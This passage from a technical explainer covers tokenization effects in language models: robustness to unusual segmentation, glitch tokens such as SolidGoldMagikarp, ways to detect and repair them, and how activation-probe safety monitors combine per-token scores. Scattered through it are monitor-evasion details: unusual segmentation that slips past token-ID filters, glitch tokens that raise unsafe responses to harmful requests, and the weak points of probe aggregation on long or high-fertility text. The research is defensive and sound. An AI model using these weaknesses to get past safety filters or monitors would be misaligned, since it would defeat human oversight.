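These shares are surprisingly high, since the models had never trained on such input. But they are averages, and some individual losses were large. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 39.6% with random segmentation and to 32.4% with single characters, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen2.5 lost only 1.8 and 2.6 points on the same questions. In general, models did worse as the segmentation became finer.

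For some tasks, an unusual segmentation works better than the canonical one. Llama 3.1 8B counted letters correctly 73.5% of the time when each character was a token, compared with 66.5% under the canonical segmentation. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about what a piece of code does rose from 68.6% to 82.9%.

Accuracy rose most on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers, from 36.5% to 70.2%. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. The researchers instead grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, which gives 8, 492, 079 and 913. Each group then always stands for the same power of a thousand, which makes numbers of different lengths easier to line up.

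Because models can interpret text that is split into tokens in an unusual way, a filter that searches prompts for particular token IDs can miss a word that the model still responds to.

### Why instruction tuning matters

By contrast, when Zheng and colleagues gave character-level prompts to models that had only been pretrained, the output was mostly gibberish, with spellings such as "haviin" and "hoome". At best, 32% of the words in the output were among the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement came with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests and responses.

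To find which part of this training matters, the researchers tuned a small Llama model several times, changing one thing each time. With normal instruction tuning, 79% of the words in its answers were common English words. This fell to 7% when they removed the template that separates the request from the response, and to 18% when they kept the template but filled both parts with pieces of a single response. So the model needs to learn that the request and the response are separate texts by different speakers.

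The researchers suggest that pretrained and instruction-tuned models both recognise the words but treat them as misspelled. A pretrained model continues a text in the same style, so it adds more misspellings, while an instruction-tuned model writes a fluent answer whatever the request looks like. Two further tests on Llama 3.1 8B support this. When asked to repeat a word split into characters and correct any typos, the pretrained model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 92.0%. But when asked to choose between such a word and one with a real spelling mistake, they identified the mistake only 48.2% and 55.8% of the time respectively, close to chance.

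Gibberish is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't recognise a text. A researcher who uses an unusual segmentation to test unlearning in a pretrained model could mistake a failure to write fluently for a loss of knowledge.

The same distinction explains why models can do so well on these benchmarks and so badly on prompts that end inside a token. In the benchmarks, the model reads an unusual segmentation but writes its answer in canonical tokens. When a prompt ends in "processin", the model has to continue the unusual segmentation itself, and it has learned to give such continuations a very low probability. Models are therefore much closer to invariant when reading text than when writing it.

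### Larger losses in other languages

English takes up a large share of most vocabularies, so results from English may overstate how well models handle alternative segmentations. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. With random segmentation, Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9% of its performance on average, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7%. With one token per character, the drops were 41.0% for Llama, 16.1% for Qwen and 20.9% for Gemma.

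Llama 3.1 8B also appears in the English study, where it lost only 12.3% with random segmentation. The two studies used different tasks and sampling methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the English figure understates the problem. Larger models did somewhat better. On questions about a passage of text, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 dropped by 14.6% and the 14-billion-parameter version by 10.8%.

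Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in languages with higher fertility (more tokens per word). They also used individual science questions to estimate, within each of four languages, how the number of tokens per word affects the odds of a right answer after random segmentation, controlling for whether the model was right before it. In English, one more token per word cut the odds to about a third of what they were (a coefficient of −1.11, and $e^{-1.11} \approx 0.33$). The effect was nearly as large in Chinese but much smaller in Italian and Basque, where the odds fell by about 13%. Ghosh and Jyothi didn't separate fertility from related causes, such as the amount of training text in each language.

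The test also tells us little about languages that a tokenizer already splits into very small pieces, because few other segmentations are possible. Qwen3's tokenizer cuts Gujarati almost into single characters, which leaves about 13 valid segmentations of a typical sentence, compared with about 10⁶⁰ for Gemma 3's. Random segmentation lowered accuracy on Gujarati science questions by 1.7 points for Qwen3 and 4.2 for Gemma 3, but Qwen3's smaller loss doesn't show that it is robust, because its input barely changed. The researchers left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of their main results for this reason.

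Finer segmentations also make the prompt longer, which could explain part of the damage. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi used only segmentations within 5% of the canonical length. With slightly longer ones, accuracy on science questions still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic, but in English, French and Chinese the difference almost disappeared. These segmentations probably leave most of the canonical tokens in place, so the test can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of moving the boundaries.

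Hidden states also change with segmentation. The researchers took the final hidden state at a sentence's last token and searched for the sentence in another language with the most similar state. For all three models, this search found the right translation most often with canonical segmentation. Other segmentations reduced accuracy most for widely used European languages and only a little for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A probe that works on canonically segmented text may therefore be less accurate on other segmentations, even when the model still answers correctly. Training on varied segmentations slightly reduces the losses in accuracy.

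### Fourteen models that differ only in the tokenizer

Llama and Qwen differ in training data and design as well as tokenizer, so comparing them can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with different tokenizers on the same documents in the same order. The models have the same architecture and about a billion parameters each, not counting the vocabulary tables. Any token shared by two vocabularies started with the same embedding in both models. About 40% of the training tokens were English, and Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi made up 15% each.

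The test starts from easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers translated them and added variations that real users might produce, such as typing errors, missing accents, dialect words or characters typed on a foreign keyboard. With additional questions on arithmetic and science, the test has about 5,000 items.

The test measures how well a model handles realistic changes to text that often change its segmentation. It isn't a strict test of segmentation invariance, because most of these changes alter the string itself. For example, changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made six of the 14 models answer wrongly, although both words can be single tokens.

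The average drop over all models and types of change was 24%. Decorative Unicode letters caused the largest drop, 53%, while typing errors and similar noise caused drops of 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. Writing Chinese questions in Latin letters caused a drop of 60%. Small changes in notation also mattered. All 14 models recognised "m^3" as a unit of volume in plain text, but only eight did when it was formatted as LaTeX, and only two when the LaTeX version also had braces around the exponent.

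| Tokenizer | Vocabulary entries | Training text (GB) | Accuracy on unchanged questions | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 259 | 100 | 80% | 22% |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 | 76% | 17% |
| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 287 | 86% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 264 | 84% | 25% |
| Comma | 64,000 | 279 | 84% | 22% |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 446 | 83% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 452 | 87% | 26% |
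| Tekken | 130,000 | 437 | 85% | 27% |
| Qwen3 | 151,646 | 411 | 88% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 467 | 85% | 24% |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 438 | 83% | 22% |
| Aya | 255,029 | 468 | 84% | 26% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 | 86% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 471 | 86% | 26% |

### Why a small English vocabulary did best

TokenMonster had the smallest drop, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes entirely from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because it splits the same word more consistently. Gemma 2 has separate entries for "hello" depending on whether it has a capital letter and whether a space comes before it. TokenMonster treats these as the same word, and it looks ahead in the text before choosing a token. This explanation fits the results for capitalized text, which lowered the models' accuracy by 14% on average but raised the TokenMonster model's accuracy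 by 3%.

However, TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on unchanged questions, and a model that starts lower can fall less before it reaches the level of guessing. TokenMonster's relative drop of 17% from 76% leaves about 63%, while Qwen3's drop of 26% from 88% leaves about 65%. These are rough estimates because the two columns average over different sets of questions. TokenMonster's accuracy therefore drops less, but it isn't clearly higher on altered text.

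The comparison is also complicated by differences in the amount of training text. Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, but a token from a larger vocabulary usually covers more text, so the XGLM model was trained on nearly five times as much text as the ByT5 model. When the researchers retrained four of the models on identical text, their drops were 23–25%, compared with 22–26% before, and Comma lost its lead over the other three. TokenMonster wasn't among the four.

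Chance also affects the size of the drop. Three models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer and different random starting values had drops of 24%, 26% and 27%. Most of the differences in the table are no larger than this spread, and only TokenMonster clearly stands out.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer affects robustness more than model size or the amount of training does. In their own models, going from 300 million to 7 billion parameters reduced the drop only from 26% to 22%. But the released Qwen3 8B base model had a drop of only 11%, compared with 26% for their Qwen3 model, which uses the same tokenizer and has nearly the same accuracy on unchanged questions. The released model is larger and was trained for much longer, so a lot of training can apparently make up for much of the tokenizer's effect.

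### What vocabulary size does

Vocabulary size alone explains little of this. The five models with at least 200,000 entries had an average drop of 24%, the same as all 14 together. TokenMonster and Phi-3 have almost the same number of entries, but their drops were 17% and 25%. On dialects, old spellings and similar variation, TokenMonster tied for the smallest drop and Phi-3 had the largest.

The way a tokenizer prepares text can matter more than its vocabulary size. XGLM and Gemma 2 both have about 256,000 entries, but XGLM has a smaller drop only because its tokenizer converts decorative Unicode letters to ordinary ones before splitting the text. Without that category, both have an average drop of 23%. The conversion discards information, so a model with this tokenizer can't write decorative letters.

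Models with larger vocabularies tended to score better on standard benchmarks. But they were also trained on more text, so the experiment can't show whether the vocabulary size or the extra text was responsible.

Whether a word has its own entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary can affect how likely a model is to write it. Tokenizers rank candidate pieces and keep only those above a cutoff. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) compared pieces just above the cutoff with those just below it, which are otherwise very similar. In a small model, having an entry made the same characters up to 17 times more probable. If an unlearning test measures how likely a model is to write a name, the result may therefore depend partly on whether the name has its own entry.

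## Vocabulary entries that were hardly trained

A string is easier for a model to write when it has its own vocabulary entry, but only if that entry occurred often enough in the training text. Some entries hardly occur there, so the model learns almost nothing about what they stand for. These entries are the best-understood kind of glitch token, which is a vocabulary entry that a model handles abnormally.

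### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*) found the best-known examples while clustering similar token embeddings from GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer. The same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space) and " externalToEVA", kept appearing closest to the cluster centres. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it returned "distribute". An early GPT-3 model responded to such requests with evasions, insults or spellings of unrelated words.

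The researchers then tested three models that hadn't learned to follow instructions. Each prompt gave three examples of a string and its copy, then a new string to copy.

| Model | 85 odd tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-J copied every nonsense string, so strange text alone doesn't explain its failures. The problem lies with the entries themselves.

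Rumbelow and Watkins found 374 tokens that ChatGPT or GPT-3 had trouble repeating, but they considered only 133 of them truly odd. The rest were mostly punctuation and fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT turned into "sovereignty". Later counts need this distinction because a model can fail to repeat a fragment without being confused about it.

### How an entry misses out on training

Developers often train the tokenizer and the model on different data. SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of a frequent poster in a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. Such names were probably common in the tokenizer's corpus but rare in the text that OpenAI used to train the models. The forum post *glitch token catalog almost a full clear* uses a public recreation of GPT-2's training data to trace all but two of the model's known glitch tokens to a source.

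Models that share a tokenizer provide better evidence. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, counted severely under-trained entries in many open models. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX 20B and built its tokenizer from the same dataset, and the model has only 10 such entries. OLMo v1.7 uses that tokenizer with different training data and has 178. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also share a tokenizer, but GPT-2 XL has 67 such entries and GPT-J has 200. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is on the list for GPT-J but not for GPT-2.

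BPE can also produce unseen entries when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same data. In the toy corpus of "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", BPE builds "est" from "es" and "low" from "lo". After all four merges, the segmented corpus no longer contains "es", "lo" or the single letters l, o, s and t as tokens. A model trained on this corpus would therefore get no examples of 6 of the 14 vocabulary entries.

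Real vocabularies contain the same kind of leftover merge tokens. *LiteToken* (2026) cites " includ" in Qwen's tokenizers, a token with little use once " include" and " including" have their own entries. LiteToken removes such fragments from an existing tokenizer. *Pruned BPE* (2026) instead keeps the merges but leaves rarely used fragments out of the model's vocabulary.

A single document can also create an entry, because BPE counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents contain it. Land and Bartolo traced several long entries in the code model StarCoder2 to one file about the maximum length of Java variable names. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found entries such as "PHPFHIR", which occur in only one software project, among the first 5,000 merges of a code tokenizer. An entry merged early may therefore still be rare in a model's training data.

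### What training does to an unseen entry

Each entry has an output vector as well as an input embedding. The model compares the output vector with the final hidden state to predict the next token. Many models keep the two vectors separate, but some, including GPT-2, use one vector for both.

Training adjusts an input embedding only when its token occurs in the text. Otherwise the only change comes from weight decay, which many developers use to keep weights small:

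$$e_v \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,e_v$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. For example, with $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, an embedding that gets no other updates shrinks to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps.

Output vectors change at every step, even for tokens that never occur. Leaving out details of the optimizer, the update for entry $v$ at one position is:

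$$u_v \leftarrow u_v - \eta\,(p_v - y_v)\,h$$

Here $h$ is the final hidden state, $p_v$ is the probability the model gave to the entry, and $y_v$ is 1 if the entry was the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For an unseen entry, $y_v$ is always 0, so each step pushes its output vector a little further away from $h$. Because all unseen entries get similar pushes, their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. The model thus learns never to output these entries without learning anything about their meaning.

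### Detecting under-trained entries

Land and Bartolo use these two effects to find under-trained entries without access to the training data. Their method has three steps:

1. Turn each entry into text and tokenize the text again. If this doesn't return the same entry, no ordinary text can produce it, and the researchers set it aside. (Over 1,400 emoji entries in Cohere's Command R models failed this check.) They also exclude entries that contain only part of a character.
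2. Rank the remaining entries by an indicator. For models with separate input and output vectors, this is the length of the input embedding, since short embeddings suggest little training. For the others, it is the distance from a reference direction.
3. Take the most suspicious 2% and prompt the model to repeat each one. An entry counts as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more, even in prompts that make the repetition obvious.

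The reference direction in step 2 is the average output vector over a set $R$ of entries that the researchers know to be unused, such as placeholders. They compare each entry with it by cosine distance:

$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} u_i, \qquad C_v = 1 - \frac{u_v \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_v\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

A value near 0 means the entry points in the same direction as the unused ones. This measure is more reliable than closeness to the average embedding, the clue that led to the discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp. Rumbelow and Watkins found the odd tokens near the average in GPT-2 small and GPT-J, but among the farthest from it in GPT-2 XL.

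OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Land and Bartolo could check the indicators against actual token counts. The indicators correlated strongly with the counts over the whole range, from unseen entries to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo also prompted the model with all 49,575 testable entries and confirmed that 191 were hardly trained. Of these, 175 were within the top 2% cutoff.

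The method confirmed 556 hardly trained entries in Llama 3 8B, or 0.43% of the vocabulary, and 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B, or 1.6%. Most models had between 0.1% and 1%. Not every indicator works on every model. The first version of OLMo, for example, was trained without weight decay on its embeddings, so its unseen entries couldn't be found by looking for short embeddings.

### Why a newer count is so much higher

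*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten models on three tasks: repeating the string exactly, spelling it and counting its characters. The spelling and counting tasks come from earlier work by Li and colleagues, who built the detector GlitchHunter. An entry counts as a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks. By this definition, 17.17% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens. The table shows how the share depends on the definition.

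| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

Spelling and counting are difficult even for some familiar tokens, because the model receives each token as a single vector, without its letters. The two Gemma models have the same number of entries and fail to repeat a similar share of them, but the smaller model fails at least one task much more often. The broad definition therefore measures the model's ability as well as its training on each entry. Tang and colleagues point out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting task, so failures are mostly specific to certain tokens. But those tokens could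 be long or unusual strings whose characters are harder to count.

The repetition task alone gives about 21 times as many entries for Llama 3.1 8B as Land and Bartolo confirmed for Llama 3 8B. The main reason is probably the threshold. Tang and colleagues require an exact copy, so a model fails if it completes "ignty" to "sovereignty" or drops a leading space. Land and Bartolo count only entries that the model almost never writes in any of several prompts. They also leave out partial characters, which Tang and colleagues include. Land and Bartolo's count is the better estimate of how many entries were hardly trained. Tang and colleagues' count measures how many can cause errors on these tasks.

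### Reports on commercial models

Companies don't publish the embeddings of their commercial models, so outsiders mostly have to test these models with prompts. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many hardly trained entries known from open models with the same tokenizer. They also confirmed some in Claude 2.1, but they confirmed none of their candidates in Claude 3.

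GPT-4o's larger vocabulary includes strings from Chinese lottery adverts. The open-weight models in OpenAI's *gpt oss* documentation use an extension of the same tokenizer, which lets researchers search their embeddings for suspicious entries. One of these entries is an Abkhaz word for "population". When asked to repeat it, GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word. Other companies' models have similar problems. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) reports that the DeepSeek models mistook " Nameeee" for emoji or a mathematical expression.

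Gambling adverts also appeared in OpenAI's output, according to *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. In January 2026, GPT-5.3 inserted them into code and messages in long sessions. By August, they were appearing in ChatGPT's conversation titles. OpenAI's support team said in July that it knew of the problem and expected a future model update to fix it. The outlet blames advert strings in the vocabulary, but this is an inference. The behaviour is nearly the opposite of SolidGoldMagikarp's, since a model should rarely write an entry that it never saw in training.

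The evidence for the newest models is weaker. Tang and colleagues cite a forum report of GPT-6 repeating tokens in an endless loop, but such loops can have other causes. For Claude Opus 5, they cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, where the trigger is the ordinary phrase "see the below" followed by a dash. Claude apparently mistakes the user's message for an unfinished text and continues it. This is a failure to recognise who is speaking, and nothing in the report suggests an under-trained entry.

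### What odd tokens reveal about training data

Under-trained vocabulary entries can reveal information that developers keep private. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. A leaked early version of the model also provides evidence that Mistral built it from Llama 2 70B.

*Train It and Forget It* (2025) notes that many tokenizers come with the full ordered list of merges, which earlier research used to learn about the tokenizer's training data. This is only indirect evidence about the model, since a vocabulary entry shows that a string was frequent in the tokenizer's corpus but not whether the model ever trained on it.

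### Repairing "rastructure"

Because models tolerate unusual segmentations fairly well, replacing a glitch token with better-trained pieces can help. The simplest way is to delete the merge that creates it, but other tokens may depend on that merge. In the toy tokenizer, deleting the "es" merge would also make "est" impossible, and "lowest" would go from two tokens to four.

Tang and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen3.8-27B, where "rastructure" is a glitch token and "Infrastructure" is a normal one. The tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", so deleting the merge that forms "rastructure" splits the longer word into three tokens, and the model then fails on it. Deleting the merges for all of Llama 3.1 8B's glitch tokens repaired 36.82% of them but broke 9.73% of the normal tokens. Because there are many more normal tokens, there were about 8,100 repairs and 10,300 new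 failures.

GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces only the glitch token's number after tokenization. "Infrastructure" stays a single token, while "rastructure" on its own becomes a sequence of normal tokens that spell the same string. To choose the sequence, the method searches the whole vocabulary and tests up to eight candidates in prompts. It scores each candidate $p$ for a glitch token $g$ as:

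$$U(g,p) = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

There are 12 test prompts, and the model passes $m_+$ of them with the original token. $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of failures that the candidate fixes, $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number of passes that it breaks, and $\Delta$ is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model originally passes 4 prompts, and a candidate with 2 extra tokens fixes 6 of the other 8. If the candidate breaks nothing, it scores 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495. If it breaks one prompt, it loses 0.5 and falls below the minimum score of 0.05. The best candidate must also pass separate checks before the method uses it.

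In the researchers' tests, GlitchPatch repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average across the ten models. It can't change text that contains no glitch token. Always splitting a token into the two pieces from its last merge repaired only 38–44% in the three models where the researchers tried it, so the choice of pieces matters. Methods that change the model's internals also repaired fewer glitch tokens than GlitchPatch. GlitchProber, which corrects activations while the model runs, repaired 24.63%, and the best of these methods repaired 70.73%.

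The repair also helped outside the three tasks, raising accuracy from 43.7% to 69.3% on questions about entities whose names contain a glitch token. But only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained such a token, and the repair changed the outcome of only 7 of the 489 affected questions.

### Consequences for safety techniques

A vocabulary entry doesn't always carry the meaning of its string, and this has a measured effect on safety training. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models responded unsafely to 23.4% of these requests, but to only 6.1% after GlitchPatch replaced the glitch tokens. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the tokenizer represents it, which a filter that reads only the text can't detect.

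Neither Land and Bartolo nor Tang and colleagues tested the consequences for probes and unlearning, so these are inferences. A probe may find no trace of a concept at an under-trained token because the model never associated that token with the word. The improvement on questions about entities suggests that the same model can process the word correctly when it is tokenized differently, so a negative result for one segmentation may not hold for another.

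A forgetting loss on an under-trained token lowers the probability of an entry that the model would hardly ever have written. If the model learned about the person or drug the token names from other spellings, such as the name without a leading space, that knowledge may remain. When the model then fails to repeat the name in a test, developers could mistake a glitch for successful forgetting. Developers can create this situation by finalizing the tokenizer before removing a subject from the training data, since a model learns to separate the entries it has seen from those it hasn't. Before unlearning a name, they can check for the problem with little computation by comparing the embeddings of its tokens with those of entries they know to be unused.

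## Reading a concept with a probe: which token positions to use

A probe can miss a concept when it reads an under-trained token, or a piece of a name before the name is complete. Most safety probes score every token, rather than relying on one position, and combine the scores into one result for the text. The tokenizer also affects this step because it determines how many scores each part of the text contributes.

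### One score per token

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$s_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_t}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The score $s_t$ is a single number, so a text of 200 tokens gets 200 scores. The second formula turns a score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 5 becomes 99.3%.

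*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) used linear classifiers to measure how well a straight boundary separates the classes at each layer of a network. Training one is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

### Combining the scores

The labels for training usually describe a whole text ("this request is harmful"), so developers need a rule that turns many scores into one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several, including these five:

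| Rule | Score for a text of $n$ tokens |
|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Sliding window of $M$ tokens | $\max_i \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=i}^{i+M-1} s_t$ |
| Learned attention | $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, where $\alpha_t = e^{q \cdot h_t} / \sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}$ |

In the last rule, $q$ is a second list of weights that the probe learns in training. It determines how much each position counts.

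The last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text but may not keep everything a probe needs. The mean uses every position, which dilutes a signal that appears at only a few. The maximum keeps such a signal but is sensitive to outliers. No rule is best for every concept. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for environmental topics and the maximum for social and governance topics.

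### The same passage in three tokens or nine

Suppose a text has 200 tokens. Three neighbouring words describe something dangerous, and each is a single token with a score of 5. The other 197 tokens score 0. Now suppose the same model receives the text with each of those three words split into three tokens and the rest unchanged. The text now has 206 tokens, nine of which come from the three dangerous words.

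If all nine pieces score 5, the mean score rises from 15/200 = 0.075 to 45/206 ≈ 0.218. A threshold of 0.1 on the mean then flags the 206-token version but not the 200-token version, although the text is identical. The maximum score is 5 in both versions, so a threshold of 4 on the maximum flags both.

But the first pieces of a word may well score lower, because the model computes their hidden states before it has the whole word. The last column below assumes that the final piece of each word scores 5 and the other pieces score 0. For learned attention, the table assumes that $q \cdot h_t$ is 3 at the high-scoring tokens and 0 elsewhere.

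| Rule | Threshold | 3 tokens | 9 tokens, all high | 9 tokens, only final pieces high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.218 (flagged) | 0.073 |
| Maximum | 4 | 5 (flagged) | 5 (flagged) | 5 (flagged) |
| Window of 16 | 2 | 0.94 | 2.81 (flagged) | 0.94 |
| Learned attention | 2 | 1.17 | 2.39 (flagged) | 1.14 |

The mean changes because the segmentation is uneven. If every word in the text took three tokens instead of one, and every piece of the dangerous words scored 5, the mean would be 45/600 = 0.075 again. Uneven segmentation is common because a rare drug name in an ordinary English sentence takes more tokens than the words around it.

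The maximum looks stable here, but it has two weaknesses. If the model combines the pieces of the split words poorly and their scores fall from 5 to 3, the probe misses the passage. Finer segmentation also splits a harmless text into more tokens, any of which could score high by accident. If each token independently has a 0.05% chance of this, the probe wrongly flags 9.5% of texts with 200 tokens and 26% of texts with 600.

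### Where a model represents whether its answer is right

For questions with a short factual answer, probes work better on the exact answer tokens than at the usual positions. These are the tokens that would change whether the answer is right if they were altered. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model had answered correctly. They let the models answer freely, so the answer could come in the middle of a sentence. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer tokens are those of "Hartford". The researchers used a language model to find these tokens in each response.

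The table shows the AUROC of probes at four positions, for questions from the trivia set TriviaQA and for maths problems.

| Position | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Second-to-last token of the response | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
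| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The improvement was large for maths but only 0.02 for Llama on trivia. Among the exact answer tokens, the last worked better than the first, and the token right after the answer did about as well as the last. This fits the evidence that a model has the complete name only at the name's last token. A probe therefore can't simply read from a fixed token position in the response, because the tokenizer affects where the answer ends.

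*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) builds on this result and also studies the exact tokens of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital" in a question about that state's capital.

A good position doesn't make a probe work on every task. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, the probes did no better than methods based on the model's output probabilities. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found the same kind of failure with probes at the end of the response rather than at the exact answer. Its comparison of the probes' weights suggests that models represent truth in different directions for different tasks. A poor choice of position can't fully explain these failures, because Orgad and colleagues did probe the exact answer.

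### Anthropic's probe

A harmful conversation often has no equivalent of an exact answer. The evidence may be spread over many sentences, and a monitor that runs while the model is writing has to score the text before it is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic built for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores each token as the model produces it, using hidden states from all layers.

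During training, the researchers replaced each score with the average $\bar z_t$ of the latest 16 scores, so that one odd token has little effect. They also gave each position its own weight in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label for the whole conversation, $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. A harmful conversation can begin with a harmless greeting, and a loss that weighted all positions equally would penalize the probe for giving that greeting a low score. With these weights and $\tau = 1$, a position that scores 3 counts about 148 times as much as one that scores −2, so the greeting has little effect on the loss. The highest scores also count most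 in a harmless conversation, which trains the probe to avoid false alarms.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons information from Claude. With the threshold set so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Removing both the averaging and the weights gave the worst results. A window of around 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones.

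The finished system uses the probe as a first check. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% for refusal. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how well the probe would do alone.

The window has a fixed number of tokens, so it covers less text in a language with higher fertility. With the OpenAI tokenizer that preceded GPT-4o's, 16 tokens of the greeting mentioned earlier cover about ten English words but only three Hindi ones. Anthropic's tokenizer will give different numbers, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report results by language. For a high-fertility language, a developer could test a longer window or define the window in characters instead of tokens.

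### When a few keywords dominate

Averaging over 16 tokens doesn't fully solve the problem of isolated keywords. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that such probes still flagged harmless discussions containing sensitive biological terms. Their version averages the eight highest-scoring windows instead of relying mainly on the top one. Its training also penalizes scores that vary a lot between windows in harmless conversations.

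At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raised the share of harmful conversations detected by 35.55% relative to strong existing probes. On shorter, more general high-stakes conversations, the gain over Anthropic's method was only 0.3 to 1.1 points on a measure that emphasizes low false-positive rates.

The eight windows also overlap, so they are not fully independent. A single high-scoring token raises the average of all 16 windows that contain it and could account for all eight. The penalty on varying scores may therefore be important for the result. Requiring windows that don't overlap would be a stricter test for repeated evidence.

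### Google's probes on very long texts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared many rules for combining scores on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and also tested them on long ones that combined a request with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

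| Method | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Learned attention | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Maximum for each of 20 learned directions, then summed | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Attention within windows of 10 tokens, then maximum | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Learned attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% |
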